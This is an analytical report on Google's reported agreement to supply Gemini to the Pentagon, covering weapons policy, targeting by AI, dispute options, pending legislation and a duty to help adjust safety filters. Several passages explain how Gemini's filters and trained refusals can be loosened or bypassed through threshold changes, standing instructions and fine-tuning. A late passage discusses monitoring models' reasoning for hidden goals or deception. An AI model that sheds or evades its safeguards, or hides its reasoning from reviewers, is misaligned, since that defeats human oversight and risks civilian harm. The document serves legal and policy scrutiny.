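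Most new autonomous weapons need two rounds of approval. Before formal development begins, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all agree. Before the military fields the weapon, the under secretary for policy, the vice chairman, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must approve it. They check, among other things, that the weapon works under realistic conditions, that lawyers have reviewed it, and that operators can turn it off. If the military substantially changes an approved weapon's algorithms, the weapon may need approval again.

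Semi-autonomous weapons do not need this review, and neither do some supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles by shooting at incoming objects. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review for urgent military need, though Congress now requires notice of each waiver. Some technology is outside the directive, including autonomous cyber tools and any system that is not a weapon.

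The directive may change soon. In his memorandum of 5 June, Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days, or until about 3 September, to update it, and ordered annual reviews after that. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth to ask how the rushed revision would prevent friendly fire and civilian harm, including harm from AI targeting recommendations (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). No updated version had become public by early December. The law requires the Pentagon to tell the congressional defence committees about any change within 30 days, so some members of Congress may know more than the public does.

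Google's sentence goes beyond the directive mainly in scope. It covers surveillance, which the directive does not. It might also cover autonomous cyber weapons, and software that selects targets without being part of a weapon. Its standard of human "control" could also be stricter than the directive's standard of human "judgment".

The directive has more force where it applies, because it specifies what officials "must" do and sets up a process for checking. But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive without asking Google, whereas it would normally need Google's consent to change the agreement. That consent requirement protects Google less if "appropriate" in the agreement means whatever current Pentagon policy treats as appropriate, because a looser directive would then loosen the agreement too.

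### When Gemini ranks the targets

Suppose a military headquarters gives Gemini drone footage, intercepted messages and reports from informants. Gemini produces a list of 80 possible targets, ranked by importance, with a line or two of reasons for each. An officer takes about ten seconds to approve or reject each target. Aircraft crews then strike the approved ones. Nobody has reported that the Pentagon uses Gemini this way, but the April amendment extends the model to the networks where this kind of work takes place.

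The arrangement is probably not an autonomous weapon under the directive. A semi-autonomous weapon may identify possible targets, point them out to an operator and help prioritise them, as long as the operator keeps control over the decision to select, as the officer does here. Gemini may not count as part of a weapon, in which case the directive does not apply. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, criticises this gap. It argues that officials still look for autonomy in the drone or the missile, when the software that assigns targets increasingly makes the important choice. CSIS wants the Pentagon to bring such software under the directive once it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That change would not clearly cover the example, because an officer still approves each strike.

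The words "target selection" in Google's sentence might cover this use. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or a specific group of targets "for engagement". The Pentagon could argue that Gemini only makes suggestions, and that nothing becomes a target for engagement until the officer approves it. A critic would reply that Gemini did the real selecting when it reduced thousands of people and vehicles to 80. The officer never sees the rest and has little basis for rejecting any of the 80. The Pentagon's argument fits the official definition better, while the critic's seems closer to what happens in practice. The agreement has no known definition of its own, so either could be right.

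The sentence forbids using Gemini to select targets only when human oversight and control are not "appropriate". Ten seconds of review might be enough for an operator deciding whether to shoot down an incoming rocket, but it is hard to defend when the target is a house that may have a family inside and there is time to look again. The reported wording sets no minimum review time and does not require the operator to see the underlying evidence. Pentagon officials usually respond to such worries as one did in Developments Today's *AI in the Kill Chain*, by saying that people evaluate the AI's recommendations and make the final decision, which describes who is responsible but not how carefully they check.

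Some evidence suggests that people don't check automated weapons' decisions well. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the plane as an enemy missile, and the operators had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the Patriot's operation was largely automatic and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

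A more recent case is closer to the Gemini example. In 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 interviewed six intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Some of them said they spent about 20 seconds on each person, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so their account is not proof, but it shows how a rule requiring human approval could become a formality.

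Experimental evidence is more mixed. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who worked on the 2023 directive, and the researcher Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with or without advice. In results published in 2024, people who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. People who knew a little more relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. Training might therefore help. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and they didn't have a commander waiting for an answer or lives at risk.

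None of this measures how often an officer would catch Gemini's mistakes. If Gemini were wrong as often as the officers said Lavender was, 8 of the 80 targets would be mistakes, and the officer would have about 13 minutes to find them all. It seems unlikely that many officers could do that with only a line or two of reasons to go on.

Congress has considered rules for this situation. A House version of the annual defence bill would make the Pentagon write or revise guidelines for AI that helps to develop targets or recommends attacks, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. A Senate committee's version would require that operators can supervise and stop a system, and that the military keep records of how it selected targets, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.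 Those records would at least let an investigator see how long the officer spent on each target. But the bill does not detail what human judgment would look like, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, so the Pentagon could still decide that ten seconds is enough.

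## Who decides whether a use is allowed, and what happens in a dispute?

In practice, the Pentagon decides whether a use is allowed, at least at the moment of use. If Google thought ten seconds was too little time to check a target, it could object, but the no-veto clause would prevent it from using the agreement to block the strike. Google's options afterwards depend largely on dispute and termination terms that nobody has reported.

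### What the no-veto clause denies

Under the clause, the agreement "does not confer any right to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions. It therefore gives Google no right to direct how the Pentagon carries out a lawful mission or to block one.

The clause's main effect is probably to block arguments for implied rights. Courts sometimes find that a contract gives a party a right it never mentions, because the written terms would make little sense otherwise. Without the clause, Google might have argued that the surveillance and weapons sentence implied a right to approve any project that used Gemini for targeting. That argument would now be very hard to win.

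Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, complained that Google "can't veto usage", according to Axios. That is true of lawful operational decisions, but the clause does not cover unlawful ones. It also may not cover decisions that are not "operational", such as whether to retrain a model, although no report defines the word. The agreement could still give Google weaker rights elsewhere, such as a right to be told about new uses or to leave the agreement.

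A right for Google to withdraw Gemini would cause the most argument. In the blog post *On AI Red Lines in Defense Contracts*, a former CIA lawyer recommends that AI companies negotiate a chance to review novel uses and withdraw their product from bad ones. The Pentagon could say that withdrawing Gemini in the middle of an operation amounts to a veto. Google could reply that the Pentagon is free to continue with another company's model. If the agreement has a specific termination clause, Google would probably win that argument, because courts usually prefer a specific term to a general one.

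### Why the word "lawful" helps so little

The no-veto clause would not restrict Google if the Pentagon used Gemini for something plainly illegal. But government lawyers judge legality first, and in national security they can defend a great deal as legal. The former CIA lawyer points out that courts have ruled on so few of these questions that little is definitely illegal.

One of the post's examples is an AI system that combines commercial databases with drone footage to profile every undocumented immigrant in the country. The author thinks this would violate the Fourth Amendment if the government did it to citizens. It is less certain whether the amendment protects undocumented immigrants in that situation, so the government could argue that it doesn't.

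A use that is only arguably illegal could still breach a lawful-use clause. If a court decided the legal question against the government, the use would have been outside the agreement from the start, so the author goes a little too far in concluding that such a use is not a breach. But Google would have to get that ruling first, and in the meantime the Pentagon could act on its own reading.

### A dispute, step by step

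In the earlier example, an intelligence agency has Gemini profile millions of Americans from bought records. Google may be unable to see classified work, and it learns of the project from a newspaper eight months later. It believes the agreement's sentence on surveillance and weapons rules the project out. The Pentagon replies that analysing bought records is not surveillance, and that officials oversee the work appropriately in any case.

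In a dispute, Google would presumably complain first. It would have to take the complaint to the agreements officer, who manages the agreement, and then to more senior people. A formal "protest" under procurement law would not help, because it challenges the way the government awarded a contract. Protests usually come from losing bidders, and Google won its award.

The *Other Transactions Guide* (Office of the Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition and Sustainment, 2023), the Pentagon's manual for agreements like Google's, suggests that officials negotiate an escalation process with response times. If Google's agreement has one, the Pentagon might have to answer Google by a deadline, but it would not necessarily have to pause the profiling while Google waited.

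Google could refuse to keep working during a dispute. Under a standard defence contract this would be risky, because the usual disputes clause requires the supplier to continue until the dispute is resolved (Defense Acquisition Magazine, 2025). An other transaction agreement includes no such duty unless the parties write it in, so Google may have more freedom than an ordinary contractor.

Refusing would still be risky for Google. General contract law lets one party stop performing if the other has committed a serious breach, but if a court later finds that there was no breach, the party that stopped has itself broken the contract. Google's claim of a breach would rest on a sentence that uses "should" and does not define surveillance. Refusing would also affect only the work that needs Google's staff, such as updates and engineering help, and the agency would already have eight months of profiles.

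Under the Contract Disputes Act of 1978, an ordinary contractor can send a written claim to the contracting officer and appeal an unfavourable decision to a specialist board or to the Court of Federal Claims. Tillipman writes that the Act does not cover other transaction agreements, so a company working under such an agreement has a claims procedure only if it negotiated one.

The Pentagon's guide confirms that there is "no statutory process for resolving disagreements" over the terms or performance of such an agreement. It suggests that officials write a dispute procedure into the agreement and take legal advice on alternatives to court, such as mediation. The Act would apply if the Pentagon later moved the work to a standard production contract.

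It is not known whether Google and the Pentagon agreed on a procedure for resolving disputes. The Intercept describes no dispute or termination terms in its article on the released 2025 contracts, though some may be redacted. Google's lawyers probably asked for such terms, but the Pentagon had no obligation to accept them.

Even a good dispute procedure would mostly offer Google money, and Google would have trouble saying how much it was owed. The Pentagon has paid its bills, and the profiling harmed the people in the database. Google's own losses, perhaps some resignations and a few angry customers, are hard to prove and even harder to put a dollar figure on. Tillipman expects disputes like this to take months or years to resolve.

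The Pentagon might also be able to change the terms during the dispute. The guide says officials can negotiate a right to alter an agreement without the company's consent, and should then settle in advance whether the company gets compensation. No report says whether Google accepted such a right, but if it accepted a broad version, the Pentagon could delete the sentence on surveillance and weapons.

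**Termination.** Google could try to end the agreement. The guide tells officials to set out when each side may do this, how much notice it must give and what payments are due. It says a company might want to end an agreement because the technology no longer looks commercially worthwhile or because the government is too slow to act, but it does not mention objections to how the government uses the product. It also suggests that the government may be due something if an agreement ends early, such as its investment back or a licence to software the company created for the project.

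Tillipman objects that termination comes after the contested use and withdraws the whole technology. If Google terminated the agreement over one database, it would have to pull Gemini from every task the agreement covers, including those it approves of.

The government might also refuse to stop using Gemini if Google tried to withdraw it. Tillipman cites a Washington Post report that commanders had come to depend heavily on Anthropic's Claude, and that if Anthropic had told the military to stop using it, the administration would have invoked "government powers" to keep it until a replacement was ready. Gemini is probably easier to replace, since the Pentagon announced classified-network deals with eight companies in May. That makes the government less likely to compel Google to keep providing Gemini, but it also gives Google less leverage if it threatens to leave.

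If Google sued, it would first have to find a court that could hear the case. McDowell (2022), in *Within the Orbit of the Court of Federal Claims*, rules out the federal district courts and the boards of contract appeals, which leaves the Court of Federal Claims. In McDowell's view, that court can hear a dispute over the performance of an other transaction agreement only if the company can point to a "money-mandating" law or clause, meaning one that entitles it to payment. A company without one falls into a "jurisdictional black hole", where no court can hear its case. McDowell wants Congress to require a money-mandating clause in all such agreements.

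This may be too pessimistic about ordinary disputes, such as one over an unpaid invoice. Courts normally presume that someone who breaks a contract owes damages, even if the contract does not mention them. But the presumption is weaker for promises that have nothing to do with money. In *Higbie v. United States* (2015), a federal appeals court held that the Court of Federal Claims could not hear a claim over a broken promise of confidentiality, because the agreement did not contemplate money damages. A statement that nobody should use Gemini for mass surveillance looks more like a promise of confidentiality than a promise to pay.

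Secrecy could also end the case. In *General Dynamics v. United States* (2011), two companies and the government disputed a cancelled stealth aircraft, and part of the companies' defence depended on military secrets. The Supreme Court held that the courts could not resolve the dispute and left each side where it had stood before the lawsuit. The same outcome here would leave the agency with its profiles and Google with its fees.

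None of these steps is likely to stop the project quickly. Google's best chance is to bargain, because the Pentagon wants Google's next model and help from its engineers. Google can also decline to renew the agreement. If the agreement ends in July 2027, as its database entry indicates, waiting for it to expire could be faster than suing.

### Regulation by contract

Tillipman uses "regulation by contract" to describe the wider pattern of setting rules for military AI through private deals between the government and individual companies. One objection is that nobody debates such a deal in public before it takes effect. The other is that a supplier's rights depend on details that have little to do with surveillance or weapons, such as which type of agreement the Pentagon used.

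Google's rights also depend on how the model reaches the user. If a defence contractor builds Gemini into its own targeting software, some of the restrictions may be in a separate commercial agreement between that contractor and Google. Google might then be able to enforce them against the contractor but not against the officers who use the software.

Tillipman adds that the administration is removing many of the standard rules for federal purchasing, so more depends on the negotiated terms. Ordinary contractors get a disputes procedure by default, but Google has one only if it negotiated one.

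Limits on use can be set faster by contract than by law. OpenAI added surveillance language to its Pentagon deal within days of a public backlash, whereas Congress can take years to pass a bill. A company with a unique product could also win firm prohibitions that a divided Congress would never pass. But these advantages do little for Google's agreement, because its known terms contain no firm prohibition and the public cannot press for better wording in a text it has not seen.

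### Who else could stop a use?

The Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, could investigate the profiling project. Investigators can collect documents and interview staff, and a Google employee with a security clearance could take a classified concern to them without leaking it. The investigators would check whether the project complied with the law and the Pentagon's own policies, which may be stricter than Google's agreement.

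But an inspector general can only recommend that a project stop. The defense secretary can block an investigation that involves sensitive operations or intelligence, but must then inform Congress. President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen other inspectors general in January 2025, which gives any successor a reason to be cautious.

The people in the database could sue, but they are not parties to Google's agreement, so they would have to rely on the Constitution or a statute. They would first need to show that the project affected them personally, which is hard when the project is secret. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a surveillance law because the lawyers, journalists and activists who brought it could not show that the government was certain to intercept their communications.

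A leak can change this, as it did when the exposure of the bulk collection of phone records let people show that the government had collected theirs. The newspaper story in the example might provide similar proof. A court could then order the agency to stop, which Google could not expect to achieve with a contract claim.

People abroad have much less chance of winning in court. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over an American missile strike on a Sudanese pharmaceutical factory, ruling that judges should not second-guess such military decisions. A court would probably also dismiss a lawsuit by the family of someone killed because Gemini ranked the wrong house as a target.

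Congress has the most power. It can demand documents, hold hearings, cut off money or ban a use. It also has an auditor, the Government Accountability Office. According to the *Other Transactions Guide*, a prototype agreement that provides for more than $5 million in payments must include a clause giving the head of that office access to records. Google's agreement began below that threshold, but it probably needs the clause if the Pentagon has bought much since. Auditors could then find out what the Pentagon was buying, but they could not order it to stop.

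### What Congress has passed

The laws Congress has enacted so far mostly require the Pentagon to report and plan. They come from the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual law that sets defence policy. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes the main ones.

The Pentagon must report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the act for fiscal 2026, it must also tell the defence committees within 30 days when it waives its review of such a weapon. The notice must be unclassified and give the reason and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Pentagon need not send another notice if the waiver lasts longer than expected.

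The same act requires the Pentagon to create a standard way of assessing its AI models by June 2027, and to assess its "major" systems by January 2028. A system counts as major only if at least 500 people in the department use it in a year. The 2028 deadline would therefore apply to a version of Gemini that drafts emails for thousands of people, but might not apply to one that picks targets for a headquarters of 60. A separate committee of senior officials must report by 31 January 2027 on advanced AI, including guardrails to keep decisions under human control.

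These laws could help Congress notice a problem. None of them forbids the Pentagon from using Gemini for mass profiling or target selection.

### What Congress is considering

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could go further. According to Cooper and Burke's *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (2026), the full House had passed its version by mid-October 2026, while the Senate's was still the one its Armed Services Committee had approved in June. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can become law. On 22 October, the Center for American Progress' *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* was still urging them to include strong limits.

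The Senate committee's version is more demanding. As Arms Control Today describes it, the bill would write the Pentagon's existing review of autonomous weapons into law, set standards for testing them, and create a central record of failures and near misses. It would also ban the use of AI in any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. But the committee also urges the department to "maximize uses" of military AI. The Pentagon office that would check the weapons faces a proposed budget cut of two-thirds.

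The House committee's version of the bill would mostly require the Pentagon to write its own rules. The Pentagon would have a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons, including procedures for identifying the commander responsible for each use of force, according to Basumallik and colleagues. The bill would also set up a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying new models faster, MeriTalk reports.

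*The Charge of the Silicon Brigade* (Getto, 2026) describes a separate proposal by Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as a framework for meaningful oversight of AI in military operations. The Senate committee instead took most of its text from a bill by Senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and added parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. According to Arms Control Today, the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic senators' proposals.

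The Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act, a bipartisan bill from Representatives Beyer, Barrett and Jacobs, would require "meaningful human control". For five years, it would also require the military to verify AI-generated targets against a source that does not use AI, according to *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* (2026), a Washington Examiner opinion column supporting the bill. In the earlier example of 80 ranked targets, the officer could no longer rely on Gemini's one-line reasons. Independently confirming each target would take far longer than ten seconds. The bill was still a proposal when the column appeared in August.

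### Which of these would override a lawful-use contract?

Any statute that bans a use would override Google's agreement without a change to its text, because the permission and the no-veto clause both cover only what is lawful. Google still would not have a veto, but it would have a much stronger basis for objecting.

The Senate committee's text would have this effect for nuclear launch decisions and for weapons that operators cannot supervise or stop. It would also require autonomous systems to comply with Pentagon policy, so an officer who ignored the department's weapons directive could be breaking the law as well as an internal rule. But the Pentagon could still rewrite much of that policy. For at least the first five years after it took effect, the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act would make it unlawful to attack a target that only an AI system had identified.

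The House committee's text would change much less, because it lets the Pentagon decide what the new policy says. A use that broke that policy would not clearly be unlawful, so Google's agreement might still allow it. Reporting programmes and assessment deadlines would not narrow what the agreement allows.

Either version of the defence bill would probably still allow the profiling project, since both focus on weapons. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would have done more to stop it by restricting the purchase of such records, but it never became law.

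## What must Google do when asked to adjust safety settings and filters?

Google must "help in adjusting" its AI safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a news summary that Turner (2026) quotes in *Why I left Google DeepMind*. This clause addresses cases where Gemini declines to help with a use that is lawful and within the contract. The duty presumably covers filters that any business customer can already turn off. It may also cover safeguards that Google normally lets nobody change, and perhaps even retraining the model.

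### What can make Gemini decline a request

Before releasing a model, a developer trains it to refuse certain requests, such as for help building a bomb. The model's weights store this tendency along with everything else it has learned, so there is no separate switch for it. Careful wording sometimes gets around a trained refusal, but reliably removing one usually takes more training.

Standing instructions, which Google calls system instructions, are text that a customer's software sends to Gemini with each user's request. A customer might use them to tell Gemini not to answer questions about politics (an example Google gives) or that its users are military analysts. Gemini usually follows these instructions.

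Filters are programs separate from the model that check the text going into it or coming out of it. For each kind of harm, Google's adjustable filters score how likely a response is to be harmful and how severe the harm would be, and the customer sets the level at which the filters block it. In an example from Google's *Safety and content filters*, a response scores 0.95 out of 1 for the probability of dangerous content but 0.43 for severity. By default, one high score is enough to block a response, so a filter set to block only high scores would still stop this one, and the user would get an empty answer.

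Customers can also add their own checks. For instance, they can use a second, cheaper Gemini model to compare each request or answer with their rules, and other tools to mask personal data before the main model receives it.

Changing one of these controls does not change the others. Google notes that its filters "don't directly influence the model's behavior", so turning one off will not help an analyst if Gemini refuses a request because of its training.

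### What ordinary customers can already change

Google's *Understand and configure safety settings*, which covers Gemini 4, lists four main adjustable categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material and dangerous content. Dangerous content includes instructions for using weapons or committing other harmful acts. Customers can make each filter stricter or looser, or turn it off. In recent models these filters are off by default, according to both *Safety and content filters* and Google's *Safety settings*. Customers also write their own standing instructions and choose their own extra checks.

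Adjusting the safety settings cannot change Gemini's basic training or its fixed filters. The fixed filters include one that blocks child sexual abuse material and one that blocks responses that might expose sensitive personal data, such as bank account or national identity numbers.

It is less clear how Google's fixed protections treat weapons. The documentation that covers Gemini 4 also describes built-in protections against cyberattacks and "dangerous weapons" that are always active and that customers cannot disable. *Safety and content filters* does not list these among its fixed filters. They may be newer, or partly a result of training. Weapons therefore fall under both an adjustable category and a fixed protection, and Google does not explain which requests each one covers, which a military customer would need to know.

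None of the adjustable categories covers surveillance. If an intelligence agency used Gemini to profile millions of Americans from records it had bought, these filters would probably not block the work. The filter for personal data might block a profile that included someone's bank account number, but the agency could leave the number out. Only Gemini's training would be likely to hinder the agency, and Gemini might still comply because a request to summarise one person's purchases and travel looks much like ordinary office work.

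An ordinary customer who turns off a filter still has to follow Google's rules on prohibited uses, which are included in the standard terms for the disconnected version of Google's cloud. The Pentagon's permission to use Gemini for any lawful government purpose probably replaces those rules, so when the Pentagon turns off a filter, company policy may no longer restrict how it uses Gemini.

### A damage report goes through the safeguards

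Suppose an analyst gives Gemini a 40-page report on a lawful air strike against an ammunition depot. The report describes the bombs, how far they penetrated and which bunkers survived. It also lists the identity card numbers of twelve people who died there. The analyst asks for a two-page summary and a recommendation on which bunkers the military should strike again, which is routine staff work.

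The adjustable filters would be off under Google's usual settings. But an administrator might have turned on the dangerous-content filter for everyone on the network, perhaps to stop careless use. A summary that repeatedly mentions explosives and blast damage could easily score high enough for the filter to block it. The administrator could then raise the blocking threshold without Google's help.

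Google's fixed protection against dangerous weapons might also block the summary, since a detailed account of how a bomb broke through concrete resembles instructions for doing so. Google acknowledges that filters "may occasionally block benign content". If the summary repeated the identity card numbers, the personal data filter could block it too. The analyst could request a version without the numbers, but it wouldn't help someone trying to identify the dead.

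Gemini might then write the summary but decline to say which bunkers to strike again. The Intercept reported that the consumer version of ChatGPT, when asked to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, replied that it could not provide "a prioritization scheme". A standing instruction explaining the analyst's job might get Gemini to answer, but if it did not, the Pentagon would need a model with different training.

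The example shows why a military customer would want Google's help adjusting the filters. Filters and trained refusals respond mostly to what a request looks like, and they cannot check whether a strike is lawful. They might block the analyst's summary and allow an illegal request written in bland language.

Refusals can still help prevent mistakes. If a model refuses to rank houses as targets, an officer has to stop and find another way to do it, and someone may notice a mistake in the meantime. This protection is unreliable, but it may matter more on a classified network, where few outsiders can see what is happening.

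### How far does the duty go?

On the narrow reading, Google promised ordinary technical support. Its documentation uses "safety settings" for the choices a customer makes and "safety filters" for the programs that block text. If the contract uses the terms the same way, Google has to help the Pentagon set those filters, and the clause does not cover Gemini's training. In a press statement quoted by Engadget, Google described the deal as access to "our commercial models" on "industry-standard practices and terms", which fits this reading.

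Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI reads the clause much more broadly. Transformer quotes Bullock as saying that the contract "appears to obligate Google to remove any technical safeguards" that stop the Pentagon from achieving a lawful purpose. Bullock adds that domestic mass surveillance and autonomous targeting can both be lawful in some circumstances. Google could therefore have to remove a safeguard against uses that both sides agreed "should not" happen. Bullock contrasts this with OpenAI, which has claimed that its technical safeguards would prevent such uses.

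Bullock's reading fits the Pentagon's general policy, since Hegseth's January memo called for models without usage limits. On the narrow reading, the Pentagon would hardly need the clause, because customers can already turn off the adjustable filters. The clause makes more sense if it covers at least some safeguards that ordinary customers cannot change, such as the fixed filters for weapons or personal data.

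However, contracts often include promises of routine support, and the Pentagon might need more help than usual on a network that Google cannot reach from outside. "Help in adjusting" is also weaker than "remove". A company can help adjust a filter by making it more accurate, so that it lets damage reports through and still blocks instructions for making nerve gas. Bullock was working from the same short paraphrase as everyone else, which can hardly support a claim stronger than "appears to".

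The clause therefore probably covers more than the four adjustable categories, but there is little evidence that it covers retraining. The General Services Administration's March draft contained the same broad permission as Google's deal and exempted suppliers from retraining their models. No report mentions a similar exemption for Google, though a reporter summarising the clause in one sentence might well have left it out.

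Some evidence suggests that Google had already changed more than filters. In a February message to colleagues, Turner cited press reports that Google had "removed some model-level restrictions" for the Pentagon's unclassified work. Turner does not claim to have seen the change. "Model-level" could mean that Google changed Gemini's training or only the settings for one model.

It is also unclear from the reports whether Google may decline a request. The company might accept a change to the filter for personal data but object to removing protections against help with biological weapons. If the agreement exempts no safeguards, Google would need other grounds to object, perhaps that the request served no lawful purpose. It is unknown whether the Pentagon must explain why it wants a change, how quickly Google must respond, or who pays for the work. An open-ended duty to retrain a leading model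 would be expensive, so Google's lawyers had a commercial reason to limit it, regardless of any concern about safety.

The Pentagon might not always need Google's help to reduce Gemini's refusals. Google's standard terms for its disconnected cloud cover customers who fine-tune a Google model, or train it further on their own data. Only the customer may use the resulting model, and Google may not access it. If the Pentagon's version of Gemini supports fine-tuning and the same terms apply, the military could train it on thousands of targeting questions paired with answers, and the model would probably decline fewer such questions.

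### The document about "minimal refusal rates"

A contract document that the government released in September 2026 shows that the Pentagon wanted at least one company to change how often its models refuse requests. The document, labelled P00003, updates OpenAI's 2025 prototype agreement. Under it, OpenAI was to test and refine "Mission Models" for national security problems. According to The Intercept, the document defines these as models "designed for national security use cases" with "minimal refusal rates".

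OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said the company had "never agreed" to such language. He said that the document appeared to be an earlier draft from the Pentagon, that OpenAI had rejected the language, and that the final agreement does not include it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Bliss's denial is narrower, because "active" would exclude an earlier version that the two sides had since replaced.

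A Justice Department lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed version, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. The lawyer eventually promised the correct version but gave no definite date. Trevor Tiedeman, a Pentagon official, suggested there might be "some stray voltage or wires crossing" in the release. Tiedeman promised a full explanation, then stopped replying.

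OpenAI's explanation is plausible, since government offices sometimes release the wrong file and companies sometimes reject proposed wording. But a separate document that both sides signed on 6 February indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to some expanded version of P00003. The 27 February contract for classified networks also keeps the heading about Mission Models, though all the text under it is redacted. OpenAI may therefore still be refining special models for the Pentagon under a different definition. The correct version of P00003 would resolve much of this uncertainty.

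Even as a draft, the document is good evidence of what the Pentagon was asking for. The definition is about models, and turning off the filters around a model isn't enough to make it refuse rarely. The definition doesn't specify which requests the models should stop refusing. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably means "little or no safeguards". That may be too strong, because a model could answer nearly every question about damage reports and still decline to help design a biological weapon. Khlaaf also objects to companies deciding which guardrails constrain a military, which she considers a state's responsibility.

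The document is not direct evidence of Google's terms. The Pentagon was negotiating with both Google and OpenAI in early 2026 and probably wanted similar things from them, so it may well have shown Google a similar draft. Google might have rejected it, as OpenAI says it did. The duty to "help in adjusting" settings could then be a compromise, or it could be a milder description of the same demand.

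### What "API access" means on a classified network

Google's press statement described the deal as "API access to our commercial models, including on Google infrastructure". This wording may suggest that Google keeps some supervision, because API requests on the ordinary internet go to Google's own data centres, where Google could in principle check them for misuse.

Turner, who left Google DeepMind over the deal, calls the phrase misleading. A commander would not send details of a secret mission to Google's normal servers. Turner guesses, without claiming inside knowledge of the installation, that Google instead delivers servers that run Gemini inside a secure government facility and that the facility sends nothing back to the company. Google's statement would still be accurate, because the military's software would reach Gemini through an API.

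Google's product documents support it. Customers can host the air-gapped version of Google Distributed Cloud in their own buildings, and a Google datasheet describes it as "built to remain disconnected in perpetuity". According to Google, someone installs the software by downloading it elsewhere, copying it to a portable drive and carrying it in. Gemini became generally available on this system in August 2025, as SiliconANGLE reported in *Gemini AI lands on Google Distributed Cloud for secure on-premises adoption* (2025). Google's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped*, last reviewed a week before the April signing, lists Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash as covered at Impact Level 6, the Pentagon's level for secret data.

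Nobody has confirmed that the Pentagon uses this product under the April amendment. "Including on Google infrastructure" might also refer to an isolated data centre that Google runs for the government. Either way, a secret network would be separate from Google's commercial cloud, so Turner is very probably right that Google's usual systems receive nothing.

Turner may be less right about what Google's employees could see. Google's standard terms distinguish installations that Google operates from ones that the customer operates. If Google operates the Pentagon's installation, employees with security clearances might see how heavily people use Gemini, or even read some requests while fixing a fault. But they could not describe classified work to colleagues who lack clearances, so the managers who decide Google's policy might still learn nothing.

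### What Google could monitor

On a disconnected network, Google would not see requests, answers or blocked responses. It could not spot a sudden run of a million personal profiles, or tell whether an officer had turned off a filter for one afternoon or permanently. It also could not reverse a change remotely. If Google helped loosen a fixed filter and later regretted it, the company would have to send new software and rely on the Pentagon to install it.

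The Pentagon could do the monitoring itself. The filters can run on the local servers, and Google's list of services for secret data includes tools for logging, audit logging and monitoring. With the right settings, an inspector could later see who asked Gemini to rank a target and what it answered. The reported clauses do not require anyone to keep such records or show them to Google.

Turner also worries that Gemini itself might deceive its users. Many models write out some of their reasoning before they answer, and trained reviewers can read this "chain of thought" for signs that a model is hiding something or pursuing a goal of its own. Turner expects that a secure military data centre will not have such reviewers by default. In Turner's view, Google's engineers need not read military secrets, but somebody with the right training should check the reasoning. The Pentagon could hire or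 train reviewers, but it is not publicly known whether it has.

AI suppliers may not know how the military uses their models. On the first day of the 2026 war with Iran, an American air strike hit a school in the town of Minab and killed about 120 children. The military was using Anthropic's Claude during the campaign, including for "target identification", according to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Intercept. When Bloomberg News asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company's tools had played a part in the strike, he said he did not know.

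Amodei's answer does not show that Claude helped choose the school as a target. Someone at Anthropic with a clearance may also have known more than he did, or more than he could share. But even after Anthropic had publicly fought the Pentagon over military uses of Claude, its chief executive could not say whether the model was involved in one of the war's most notorious strikes. Google has even less reason to expect an answer, because no reported term entitles it to one.

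A limited reporting duty could have helped without exposing military plans. The standard terms for Google's disconnected cloud already require customers to tell the company promptly about a security breach that exposes or alters its models. The Pentagon could similarly agree to tell Google when Gemini contributes to a serious error, and to describe the type of mistake without naming the target. Otherwise, if Gemini put a school on a target list after Google had helped loosen its filters, Google might never learn whether the change contributed to the error.

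## How do Google's terms compare with those of OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic?

Google's reported terms are weaker than OpenAI's on surveillance and on who controls the safeguards, but they may cover more of the work of choosing targets. Anthropic had firmer limits than either company, and the Pentagon cut ties with Anthropic after it refused to drop them. Almost nothing about xAI's terms is public.

### What OpenAI has published

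OpenAI reached its deal for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. OpenAI's statement the next day, *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), quotes several clauses word for word.

The permission resembles Google's. The Pentagon "may use the AI System for all lawful purposes", as long as the use also fits "operational requirements, and well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published text does not define those protocols.

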